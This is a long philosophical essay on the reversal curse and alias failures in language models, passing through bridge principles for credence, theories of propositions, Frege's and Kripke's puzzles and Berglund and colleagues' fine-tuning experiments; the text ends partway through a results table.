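# The reversal curse and coreferring names: do language model probabilities attach to sentences or to propositions?

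## Sentences, propositions and degrees of belief

The reversal curse is a failure of generalisation in large language models. A model that has learned a fact from its training text in the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when a question supplies B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In their best-known case, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but did not answer "Tom Cruise" when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

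Models also make mistakes with coreferring names, which are different names for the same thing. The DJ David Guetta, for example, has also worked under the name Jack Back. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Pythia-12B for the occupation of the person under each name. It gave "DJ" for David Guetta and "actor" for Jack Back.

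Someone who thinks that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can normally also say who her famous son is, and it is natural to credit that person with one belief that has two wordings. It is harder to credit a language model with one such belief, because its answers depend on probabilities that differ between the two wordings. Perhaps the probabilities attach to strings (particular sequences of words or tokens), whatever those strings mean. Or perhaps the model has a state about the fact itself but can reach it only through certain cues. Choosing between these readings requires being clear about what the probabilities are, since none of the numbers a language model outputs is obviously a degree of belief.

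### From tokens to strings

A language model is a function. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. Inside the network each token becomes a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these vectors in the light of the surrounding tokens, and the last layer turns the result into a score, or logit, for each candidate. Scores can be positive or negative and of any size, so a function known as softmax converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

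p(k) = exp(x(k) / T) ÷ Σ exp(x(i) / T), summing over every token i in the vocabulary

Here x(k) is the score of token k, and T is the temperature, which the user can set. If the scores of two tokens differ by 2, the higher-scoring token is about 7.4 times as probable as the other at T = 1, but about 2.7 times as probable at T = 2.

Training adjusts the network's weights so that the token that came next in the training text receives a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen body of text. Information that a user supplies in-context is part of the prompt and does not change the weights.

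The chain rule gives the probability of a string as the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of each later token given the tokens before it.

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001 as the start of a text, then "is" 0.2, "in" 0.05 and "France" 0.3. Multiplying these gives the string "Paris is in France" a probability of three in a million. This low probability does not reflect doubt about geography. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that fifty words in a row at 0.8 each have a probability of only about 0.000014, which is why engineers usually work with logarithms of these numbers. To get the probability of an answer given a question, one multiplies only the factors for the answer's tokens.

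### Propositions and credences

A proposition is what a sentence says, and different sentences can express the same proposition. For example, "It is raining" and "Il pleut" express the same proposition when spoken at the same place and time. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish credences from beliefs about chances. Having a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France means believing it very firmly, which is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France.

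According to probabilism, the standard view, credences should obey the laws of probability, so a person with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France should have credence 0.01 that it is not. String probabilities obey the same laws, but over a different set of alternatives. The model spreads its probability over all possible texts, and each text excludes every other. The probabilities of the texts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Europe" therefore can't add up to more than 1, although a sensible person gives both propositions a credence near 1. The probabilities of the strings "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" also need not add up to any particular total.

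An invented example shows how much the two kinds of number can differ. Suppose that in a corpus of one million sentences, everyone who writes about the Calder footbridge is certain that Joan Petrie designed it, but they usually put her name first. Suppose also that each phrase is a single token and that a model matches the frequencies of the corpus perfectly.

| Sentence | How many sentences open this way | How many of those go on to state the fact | Probability of the continuation | Probability of the whole string |
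|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Joan Petrie / is the designer of the Calder footbridge" | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.00009 |
| "The designer of the Calder footbridge / is Joan Petrie" | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.000009 |

One string is ten times as probable as the other because of word order alone. Every writer in this corpus is equally sure of the fact in both orders, and a reader of all million sentences would have no reason to be surer of it in one order than in the other.

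In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) state this in general terms. A string's probability depends on how probable it is that someone expresses a given message, and on how probable it is that the message is expressed in that form. Hu and colleagues allow that one meaning may have several equally good wordings, but to keep their mathematics simple they treat the choice of wording as part of the message. In the example, the message has a probability of 99 in a million, and writers who express it put the name first ten times out of eleven. An improbable message can make a grammatical string less probable than an ungrammatical one. In one of their cases, GPT-2, an early model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", since people on Earth seldom write about several moons.

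What people write also differs from what they believe. Most bananas people eat are yellow, but writers have little reason to mention it. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green. They conclude that word probabilities would match event probabilities only if the training text reported events faithfully and in their true proportions, which it does not.

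Berglund and colleagues suspect that something like the footbridge pattern explains the Tom Cruise case, because few texts put a celebrity's parent before the celebrity. But unequal word order cannot fully explain the reversal curse. In the footbridge corpus, the continuation has the same probability, 0.75, in both directions. When Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented people, the correct name was no more probable after its description than a random name was, and their training text never contained those facts in the reverse order. If the twelve description-first sentences were removed from the footbridge corpus, the frequency of the reverse continuation would be zero out of zero. A model could then no longer find the right probability by copying frequencies, and would have to generalise from the ninety name-first sentences.

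### Bridge principles

Keeling and Street point out that language models assign output probabilities to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions. Inferring a model's credences from its output probabilities therefore requires a principle that connects the two, and they consider several such bridge principles.

The *simple bridge principle* takes a model's credence in X to be the probability of the token "Yes" after a prompt that asks whether X. For example, if "Yes" had probability 0.60 after the prompt "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", the model's credence that he did would be 0.60. But "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition, and nothing justifies counting only one affirmative answer.

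The *additive bridge principle* repairs this by adding up the probabilities of "Yes" and all its equivalents. If the other affirmations together get 0.12, the credence rises to 0.72. But a model always gives some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke" (Keeling and Street's examples). If the denials get 0.08, affirmation and denial add up to 0.80, whereas credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1.

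Dividing the probability of affirmations by the combined probability of affirmations and denials gives 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. Hofweber and colleagues adopt this ratio as their account of credence in language models, under the name Minimal Assent Connection. Keeling and Street reject it because some of the excluded tokens, such as "probably" and "unsure", express a legitimate attitude to the proposition, and there is no evident way to merge, say, 0.12 on "probably" with 0.72 on "yes". Hofweber and colleagues reply in effect that such words are comments on the model's own confidence, and that a measure of credence should leave them out so that one can check whether the comments match the measured credence. That seems a fair reason to exclude them, but it makes the ratio depend on a stipulation about which outputs count, and other stipulations are possible.

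Another of Keeling and Street's objections matters more for reversed sentences and aliases. Models can return different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". Hofweber and colleagues write their formula as a credence in a proposition p, but the prompt needs a sentence in the place of p. If a model favours "yes" strongly for "Is David Guetta a DJ?" and weakly for "Is Jack Back a DJ?", the formula returns two numbers and has no rule for choosing between them. Temperature also changes all of these probabilities, and users can set it themselves. Keeling and Street suggest fixing it at its training value, usually 1, which removes the arbitrariness, but the wording of the question has no comparable default.

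### The argument from the failures

It is tempting to conclude that there was never a credence to find, only numbers attached to wordings. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A credence in a proposition should be the same for every sentence that the model understands as expressing that proposition.
2. Reversed sentences express the same proposition, and so do sentences that differ only in coreferring names.
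3. The model's probabilities differ sharply between such sentences.
4. So the model's probabilities are not credences in propositions. They attach to sentences.

If premise 3 is about the probabilities of whole strings, it is true but does not advance the argument, as the footbridge example shows. To do so, it must be about the probabilities of answers to questions, or about probabilities that a bridge principle has already converted into degrees of belief.

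Premise 1 covers only sentences "that the model understands as expressing that proposition". A person who has never heard that Jack Back is David Guetta can, without any defect in their credences, be sure that Guetta is a DJ but have no idea what Jack Back does. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether pairs of names stand for the same thing, its accuracy was only modest. Some naming failures may therefore fall outside the premise. It is disputed whether uniformity is a fair demand even when understanding is complete.

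Berglund and colleagues support premise 2 by appealing to the symmetry of identity: if A is B, then B is A. Symmetry guarantees that the two sentences have the same truth value. But the claim that they express the same proposition also depends on what propositions are, and on some accounts even replacing one name with another name for the same person changes the proposition. The Tom Cruise pair also isn't strictly a reversed identity, since one question asks for a mother and the other for a son.

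The conclusion has two parts, that the probabilities are not credences in propositions and that they attach to sentences. The first could be true for reasons unrelated to reversal. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, since nothing in its training makes truth the standard for its internal states, though fine-tuning for truthfulness may change that. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. The second part does not follow from the first. Poor performance also doesn't show that a system lacks an ability, since something may be interfering with an ability it has. Millière and Buckner (2026) carry this distinction over from cognitive science in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Berglund and colleagues similarly qualify their own result, noting that a model might infer "B is A" but not write it,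 because models learn to predict what people would write.

### Three hypotheses about storage

The argument does not settle how the model stores the fact, and there are at least three hypotheses. *String-bound storage* is the hypothesis that the model stores and scores each wording of a fact separately. The *retrieval limit* is the hypothesis that a single internal, proposition-level state serves every wording, but only some cues reach it. *Partly linked storage* is the hypothesis that wordings have separate entries that influence one another. These hypotheses make different predictions about recall (producing an answer unaided), recognition (picking the answer out when it is shown), accuracy under an alias (any name other than the standard, or canonical, one), and the inside of the network.

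| Hypothesis | Reverse recall | Recognition | Alias accuracy | Internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String-bound storage | Fails unless the training text contained the reverse wording | Fails too, unless a displayed option can act as a cue for the trained wording | Depends on how often the training text used that very name; mentions under other names do not help | A separate entry for each wording |
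| Retrieval limit | Fails for cues that training did not connect to the state | Succeeds about as well as in the forward direction | Uneven, but a better cue brings the same fact back | One state, active whenever any wording gets through |
| Partly linked storage | Weak, but better than chance | Better than recall, perhaps short of the forward direction | Rises with the frequency of the name and also with the frequency of the thing under all its names | Separate entries, with a change to one shifting the others |

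A simple failure of reverse recall, the result that made the reversal curse famous, fits both string-bound storage and the retrieval limit. Distinguishing the two depends mostly on the evidence in the other columns, where recent studies conflict.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) provides evidence for a retrieval limit. It found that nearly all the models it tested, including GPT-5, recalled fewer facts in reverse but did no worse on reverse questions when these were multiple-choice. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) draws much the same distinction, between whether a fact is available and whether a given query can retrieve it, for models that fill in hidden words in any order.

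The recognition result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the options in a multiple-choice question also act as cues. A model that has stored only the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could start from "Tom Cruise" in the list of possible sons, complete the sentence forwards, and match it to the question. This is why the table lists string-bound storage as able to pass some recognition tests. A cleaner comparison would need a task whose prompt contains nothing that can cue the forward sentence.

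The best evidence that models store facts as particular strings comes from their internal vectors. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that training models to restore hidden parts of a sentence largely cured the reversal failure. The vectors for a fact and its reverse still stayed far apart, which suggests that the models stored two entries rather than one shared concept. Distance between vectors is an indirect measure, though, because a network could encode two wordings differently and still use the same mechanisms later in processing.

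Most of the support for partly linked storage comes from the naming results. Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy under a given name often rose with how often the training text mentioned the thing under any name, even after controlling for the frequency of the name itself. Independent entries would not produce that pattern. But the hypothesis also makes the loosest predictions of the three and could be stretched to fit almost any result. If wordings influence one another, a model that has just learned "A is B" should give "B is A" at least a little extra probability, and Berglund and colleagues could detect none. A defender of partial links would have to argue that the links take more text to form than a fine-tuning run supplies.

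## When two sentences express the same proposition

According to premise 2, reversed sentences express the same proposition, and so do sentences that differ only in coreferring names. Whether this is true depends partly on what propositions are, which philosophers dispute, and partly on the sentences, because the standard examples of the reversal curse do not all have the same logical form.

### Three accounts of propositions

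Philosophers who believe in propositions largely agree on the roles propositions play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), a proposition is what a sentence expresses, is true or false in its own right, and is what people believe, doubt or know. Philosophers agree much less about what sort of thing could play these roles. Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, surveys three candidates and asks whether any one of them could play all the roles.

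On the *possible-worlds* account, which Robert Stalnaker defended, the proposition a sentence expresses is the set of possible worlds at which the sentence is true, where a possible world is a complete way that things could have been. Two sentences therefore express the same proposition if they are true at exactly the same worlds. Saul Kripke argued in the early 1970s that an ordinary name is a *rigid designator*, meaning that it picks out the same individual at every possible world. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for Venus as it appears in the evening and in the morning, respectively. If both names are rigid, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" are true at the same worlds, so they express the same proposition.

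This way of counting propositions is very coarse. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true at every world, so they count as one proposition, as do all mathematical truths. If believing something is a relation to a set of worlds, anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number. Many philosophers gave up the account for this reason, while others refine it. Jago's *Hyperintensional Propositions* extends the account to distinguish contents that are true at the same worlds, but argues that the extension relies heavily on entities much like the structures its main rival uses.

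That rival is the *Russellian* account, named after Bertrand Russell, on which a proposition is a structure built from the very things that the sentence is about. Fitts (2021), in *Can Bayesianism Solve Frege’s Puzzle?*, writes it as a tuple, or ordered list:

⟨⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩, Rₙ⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are objects and Rₙ is a property or relation. The proposition is true if the objects have the property or stand in the relation. "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" both become ⟨v, P⟩, where v is Venus itself and P is the property of being a planet. How a name presents Venus is not part of the proposition. The order of the objects matters. As the philosopher McGlone points out, the proposition that Socrates teaches Plato has the same constituents as the proposition that Plato teaches Socrates, but unites them differently.

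On the *Fregean* account, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, propositions also have structure, but their parts are *senses*, or ways of presenting things. Roughly, "Hesperus" presents Venus as the evening star and "Phosphorus" presents it as the morning star, so the two sentences about the planet express different propositions. Fregeans usually count propositions as different if a rational person could believe one without believing the other.

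The accounts differ on the four pairs of sentences below. Uriah Hawthorne is one of the fictional people in the data that Berglund and colleagues used to fine-tune their models. The table treats him as real because otherwise there would be no person to put in the Russellian tuple.

| Pair | Possible worlds | Russellian | Fregean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hesperus is bright" / "Phosphorus is bright" | One proposition | One proposition | Two |
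| "a = b" / "b = a", where a and b are names and the identity is true | One | One, since the same object fills both places | The same senses in the opposite order; no rational person could believe only one |
| "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" / "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is Uriah Hawthorne" | One, if "the composer" means the only composer | One on Russell's own analysis of "the"; otherwise two that are true at the same worlds | As for "a = b" |
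| "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" / "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" | Two | Two, since "mother of" and "son of" are different relations | Two |

The entries for Hawthorne need explaining because a name contributes its bearer to a Russellian proposition, but a description such as "the composer of Abyssal Melodies" does not contribute a person, since someone else might have written the piece. Russell analysed sentences with "the" as claims about how many things fit the description. On his analysis, "Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and its reversal both mean that exactly one person composed Abyssal Melodies and that this person is Hawthorne. If one instead gives the name and the description a place each in an ordered list, reversing the sentence reverses the list, but that is a weak reason for counting two propositions. Ostertag, in *Structured propositions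 and the logical form of predication*, reports a complaint by Jeffrey King, Scott Soames and others that many different sequences would represent the same proposition equally well, so any choice among them is arbitrary. Some differences of order may therefore belong only to the notation.

No row of the table supports both parts of premise 2 on every account. Someone who accepts the Fregean account must reject the part about names, but has no particular reason to reject the part about reversed identities. Someone who accepts the possible-worlds account can accept both parts for the first two rows, but then needs premise 1 to be restricted to sentences that the model understands as expressing one proposition. That account treats all mathematical truths as one proposition, so without the restriction, premise 1 would count against anyone who is surer of 1 + 1 = 2 than of a difficult theorem.

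### Which reversals are valid

If "is" means "is identical to", then "A is B" entails "B is A", because identity is symmetric. But "A is B" in ordinary English often means something else. "Hawthorne is a composer" attributes a property to Hawthorne, and no one would reverse it to "Composers are Hawthorne". Similarly, "Whales are mammals" doesn't entail "Mammals are whales", which is false. In these cases, a model that raised the probability of the reversed sentence after seeing the original would be making a mistake.

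Definite descriptions fall between these cases, because whether a sentence containing one can be reversed depends on whether the description fits only one person. Suppose that Hawthorne wrote Abyssal Melodies with a collaborator. Then "Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" is true, but "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is Hawthorne" is false or at least misleading, since it leaves the collaborator out. A reader who takes "is the composer of" loosely, as meaning "composed", can therefore reverse the sentence only by also assuming that nobody else composed the piece. For a reader who takes "the" strictly, the sentence already implies this. The question "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?" doesn't require the assumption, since "Hawthorne" would be a correct answer even if there had been two composers.

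The Tom Cruise pair is further from an identity. Swapping the names in "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise", which is false. An exact reversal must also replace "mother of" with its converse, the relation that holds in the opposite direction. That converse is "child of", restricted to children of women, but the usual reversal, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", uses "son of". It implies that Cruise is male, which the original leaves open, and it would still be true if Pfeiffer were his father. "Tom Cruise's mother" also picks out one person automatically, because a person has only one birth mother, whereas "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" does so only if she has exactly one son. Anyone who knows these background facts can safely infer the reversal, and most people would supply them without noticing.

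The difference in number affects how one should read probabilities. If a woman has three sons, someone who is certain of the whole family tree would name her with probability 1 when asked for the mother of any one of them, but might name each son a third of the time when asked for her son. The drop from 1 to 0.33 does not reflect any doubt. This could explain part of the gap in tests on real celebrities' parents, but not the finding, in tests on invented people, that the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

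### Frege's puzzle and Pierre

The part of premise 2 about names raises a problem in the philosophy of language that Frege posed in 1892. Anyone who understands "Hesperus is Hesperus" knows that it is true without looking at the sky, but astronomers had to discover that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true. Both names stand for Venus, so if a name contributed only its bearer to a proposition, both sentences would express the proposition that Venus is Venus, and there would have been nothing to discover. Frege concluded that names contribute senses.

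The same difficulty appears in reports of what people believe. Because Istanbul is Constantinople, one can infer from "Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia" that Constantinople does too, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*. But Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and seems not to believe that Clark Kent can, although Clark Kent is Superman. Many Russellians respond by adding a *guise*, a way in which a person takes a proposition, as Fitts (2014) describes in *Chalmers on the Objects of Credence*. On this view, Lois believes one proposition, which contains the man himself and the property of flying, under a superhero guise but not under the guise of a reporter in glasses. Fitts argues that every referentialist (a philosopher who holds that the things and properties a belief is about fully determine what is believed) ends up adding something of this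 kind, because the theory has absurd consequences without it.

Kripke's "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979) shows that the problem can arise even when no one exchanges one name for another inside a belief report. Pierre grows up in France, speaks only French, and hears that London is attractive. He sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a run-down part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and comes to assent to "London is not pretty". He does not know that Londres is London, and he has not changed his mind about the city he heard of in France.

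Two principles then generate the puzzle:

1. Disquotation: if a competent speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, the speaker believes what the sentence says.
2. Translation: if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, its translation expresses a truth in the other.

By disquotation in French, Pierre believes what "Londres est jolie" expresses, and by translation, he believes that London is pretty. By disquotation in English, he believes that London is not pretty. Neither step substitutes one name for another within a single language. A stronger form of disquotation adds that a speaker who would not assent to a sentence does not believe what it expresses. Pierre would not assent to "London is pretty", so we must now say that he both does and does not believe that London is pretty, which makes our description of his beliefs contradictory.

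Every possible description of Pierre's beliefs seems, in Kripke's words, "either plainly false or downright contradictory" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Twin Cities*, 2010). If he believes only that London is not pretty, he must have lost his old belief just by moving. If he believes only that it is pretty, we shouldn't credit his English neighbours with the beliefs they express either, since he learned English as they did. If he believes both, he has contradictory beliefs, though he may be an excellent logician and logic alone would not show him the mistake. If he believes neither, he sincerely assents to two sentences he understands without believing what they say. A later reply, *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription*, nevertheless holds that there is no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre, and some reason to assume that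 he lacks both. Nagasawa (2008) notes in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle* that the puzzle can arise without translation. In another of Kripke's cases, a man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and assumes that they are two people. He then holds conflicting opinions about one man under one name in one language.

Disquotation infers a human speaker's attitude to a proposition from their response to a sentence, as a bridge principle does for a language model. Pierre's case shows that this inference can produce a contradiction even when the speaker is fluent, sincere and logical. So if a model calls David Guetta a DJ and Jack Back an actor, the conflict between these ascriptions is not by itself a sign that the model lacks attitudes to propositions, since the same conflict arises for people like Pierre.

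### Credences under two names

In *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011), David Chalmers moves the puzzle from belief to credence. He argues against referentialism about the *objects of credence*, the things to which a successful theory of degrees of belief assigns numbers. He takes that theory to be Bayesianism, in which a credence function assigns a person's credences to propositions. On this theory, someone who learns E should change their credence in H to their earlier credence in H given E.

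Chalmers works through a numerical case in an earlier paper, *Probability and Propositions*. Utterson, the lawyer in Stevenson's story, knows that Dr Jekyll has property P. He also knows that schizophrenia affects 1 in 10 people with P, 1 in 5 with another property Q, and 9 in 10 with both. His credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is 0.1, and his credence conditional on Jekyll having Q is 0.9. Utterson then sees that Mr Hyde has Q, but he doesn't know that Hyde is Jekyll. If "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" express the same proposition, he has just learned that Jekyll has Q and should raise his credence to 0.9. But what he has seen gives him no reason to think anything new about Jekyll.

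Another of Chalmers's cases runs in the opposite direction, from evidence to an identity. In the 1980s, a writer calling herself Wanda Tinasky sent comic letters to newspapers in northern California. Some readers suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon. In 1998 an English professor, Don Foster, compared the letters with the work of a little-known poet, Tom Hawkins, and found striking similarities. Chalmers simplifies the history and supposes that Foster began with credence 0.5 in each candidate, and that the similarities had probability 0.99 if Tinasky was Hawkins and 0.01 if she was not. Foster's new credence should be

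(0.99 × 0.5) ÷ (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

This looks like ordinary good reasoning. But for a referentialist, "Tinasky is Hawkins" expresses the same proposition as "Hawkins is Hawkins". Foster's credence in that proposition was already 1, so no evidence could have raised it.

A referentialist might say that Bayesian rules govern only ideal reasoners, who would already know which identities are true. Chalmers replies that Utterson could be an ideal reasoner and still not know that Jekyll is Hyde. Knowing every true identity would require omniscience. For any sentence S, one can introduce the name "Fred" for whichever truth value S has. Someone who knew whether Fred is the value True would know whether S is true. Since S can be any sentence, someone who knew every true identity would know everything and have no use for a theory of uncertainty.

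The more promising defence uses guises, but Chalmers poses a dilemma for it. Without guises, one proposition can have two credences, so there is no credence function, because a function gives one value for each input. With guises, the inputs are pairs of a guise and a proposition, and the referent no longer determines the object of credence. David Braun, who defends referentialism about belief, replied that these objections resemble familiar objections about belief and that the same answers work equally well. He accepts that a probabilistic theory should assign credences to pairs of guises and propositions, but denies that people believe these pairs. He uses "objects of belief" to mean what "that"-clauses refer to, as in "Foster believes that Tinasky is Hawkins".

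Much of this dispute is about words. Chalmers (2016), in *Referentialism and the Objects of Credence*, concludes that by his own definitions Braun agrees with him that referentialism about credence is false, though they still disagree about what should replace it. Fitts adds that a credence function models a person's state of mind, as an equation may model a physical system, so the inputs modellers choose need not reflect what people believe. This seems right, but it doesn't affect the point that matters for language models. Chalmers, Braun and Fitts all accept that a person can, without being irrational, have a credence of 0.99 under one name and 0.01 under another name for the same thing. If people's credences can differ in this way, a gap between a language model's answers under two names cannot show that the model has no credences.

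The dispute also makes the argument's contrast between credences in propositions and probabilities of sentences seem less sharp. Braun has some sympathy for the view that guises are like sentences in a language of thought, an inner code in which we think. On that view, a credence attaches to a proposition together with something like a sentence, so a number could vary with the wording and still be a credence.

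Chalmers calls credences in sentences alone a last resort. One of his objections is that some thinkers have a credence but no sentence that expresses it. In his example, Fred stands in a hall of mirrors that contains three red balls, looks at two reflections, and wonders without words whether that ball is the same as that one. His credence should be about one third. This objection has less force for a model that processes only text, but Chalmers's other objection carries over better. Theorists usually treat the objects of credence as sets of possibilities. This explains why nobody should be more confident that Paris is in France than that Paris is in Europe, because every possibility in which Paris is in France (taking France to be in Europe) is one in which it is in Europe. Sentences do not include one another the way sets do, so a theory that assigned credences only to sentences would lose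 this explanation.

### Why a new name differs from a new order

Chalmers proposes that the objects of credence are sets of *scenarios*. A scenario is, roughly, a way the world might be that nobody could rule out by reasoning alone. In some scenarios the bright object in the evening sky is not the one in the morning sky, and in these Hesperus is not Phosphorus. That is why a rational person can doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus. But there is no scenario in which Hesperus is Phosphorus and Phosphorus is not Hesperus. So even an account designed to distinguish "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus" assigns "a = b" and "b = a" the same set of scenarios.

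An invented case shows the difference in numbers. Someone is certain that David Guetta is a DJ and has credence 0.2 that Jack Back is Guetta. If Jack Back is a stranger, they think there is a 0.05 chance that he is a DJ. Their credence that Jack Back is a DJ should be

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

So a person can reason flawlessly and still have credences of 1 and 0.24 in what is in fact the same claim about the same man. This person needs evidence about Jack Back to make the two credences match.

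Suppose that someone who understands "a = b" has credence 0.9 in it and credence 0.1 in "b = a". Given these credences, £0.90 is a fair price for them to pay for a ticket that pays £1 if a is b, and £0.10 is a fair price for them to accept for a ticket that pays £1 if b is a. If they make both trades, the payouts cancel and they lose £0.80 whether or not a is b. They could have foreseen this without learning anything about a or b. The person with credences of 1 and 0.24 would lose £0.76 on the matching trades, since Jack Back is Guetta, but they could not have foreseen that loss by reasoning alone.

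A pair of names can be exempt from premise 1 if the model doesn't know that they refer to the same thing. A reversed identity can't be exempt for that reason, because understanding "a = b" is enough to know that "b = a" follows. A large gap between a model's credences in "a = b" and "b = a", if it could be established, would therefore be better evidence that the model lacks credences in propositions than any gap between aliases.

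One way to resist this is to appeal to the Paderewski case, which suggests that a thinker can have two files on one person under one name. A model might similarly connect some information with "Uriah Hawthorne" at the start of a sentence but not with the same name at the end. It would then be ignorant of something like an identity after all. But this would be a peculiar ignorance, and the case for saying that the model understands the name would be weak.

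The more serious reply is that the tests may measure recall instead of credence. The bets show that it is irrational to have different credences in "a = b" and "b = a", but not that it is irrational to fail to think of a when given b. A concert-goer who has read that Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies may be unable to name its composer a month later, yet recognise the name at once on hearing it. Nobody would say that this person doubts the reversed sentence. Whether a model's low probability for the name counts as doubt or as a failure of recall depends on the details of the experiments.

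### Whether a model's names refer

Everything so far assumes that the names in a model's output refer to things. If "Jack Back" in the output of Pythia-12B refers to nobody, the model's sentence containing that name doesn't express the proposition that a person's sentence would, so the model can't be treating one proposition in two ways. This worry arises because a model trained only on text has never met Guetta, heard his music or seen a photograph of him.

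Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this is the wrong reason for doubt. They draw on *externalism*, the view that a word's reference depends on its history in a community of speakers rather than on what an individual speaker knows. In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a single sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved it. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. His word refers to Peano, even though his only substantive belief fits Gödel, because a chain of uses links the word to Peano. By contrast, ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing about anyone. The words in a model's training text have histories like that of Luke's "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen think the question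 to ask is whether a model belongs to the speech community in the way that Luke does, but they do not claim to have settled it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give an account of reference that does not require membership in a linguistic community. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if a page was copied by accident, because the copy has the right causal connection to words that a person wrote. They call this *derivative* reference and argue that a model's words can have it too, even in sentences that nobody has written before. Derivative reference does not easily cover one case they describe, in which they asked GPT-4 to invent a new name for a real historical figure and describe that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life was recognisably that of Robespierre, though presumably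 no training text connects that name with him. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation attributes something like intentions to the model, and they count this as evidence that it has them.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defend the opposing view. Lederman and Mahowald report that Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate, and deny that a model can have such intentions about objects it has never perceived. Others accept that history matters but doubt that a model has the right kind. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge, for instance, that using a name may require at least an implicit intention to use it as others do, and that one could deny that language models have such intentions.

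If externalists are right, "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" would refer to the same man in a model's output because of how people have used those names, even if nothing inside the network connected them. A Russellian could then say that the model's sentences express the same proposition when they differ only in which name they use, and that the model could be in Pierre's position with respect to that proposition. But we can't infer from externalism whether the model links the names internally, because Luke's case depends on the difference between what a word refers to and what its user knows.

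## What the reversal experiments measured

According to premise 3, a model's probabilities differ sharply between sentences that express the same proposition. For reversed sentences, most of the evidence comes from three experiments that Berglund and colleagues ran in 2023 on GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-1, all of which are now old models. In two of the experiments, Berglund's team wrote the training text themselves, so they knew the order in which each fact was presented. They did not know the order in the other experiment, which produced the Tom Cruise example.

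### Invented people

Experiment 1 used invented facts, so that no model could have seen them before. GPT-4 generated pairs of names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and each description was meant to fit exactly one person. The pairs were divided at random into three groups of 30. Training sentences in the name-first group always gave the name before the description, and those in the description-first group always gave the description before the name. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn the general pattern that such facts can be reversed.

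Models learn facts better from fine-tuning when the text includes paraphrases, so each fact in the name-first and description-first groups appeared in 30 versions, all in its group's order. Facts that appeared in both orders had 30 versions in each. The training set had 3,600 documents, each a short sentence about one person. Berglund's team fine-tuned GPT-3 at four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and then tested each fact with ten prompts that were not in the training text, some of them questions and others unfinished sentences. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chose its most probable token, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly. The largest model scored as follows.

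| Order in training | Prompt gives the name, model must supply the description | Prompt gives the description, model must supply the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% (forward) | 0.0% (reverse) |
| Description first | 0.1% (reverse) | 96.7% (forward) |

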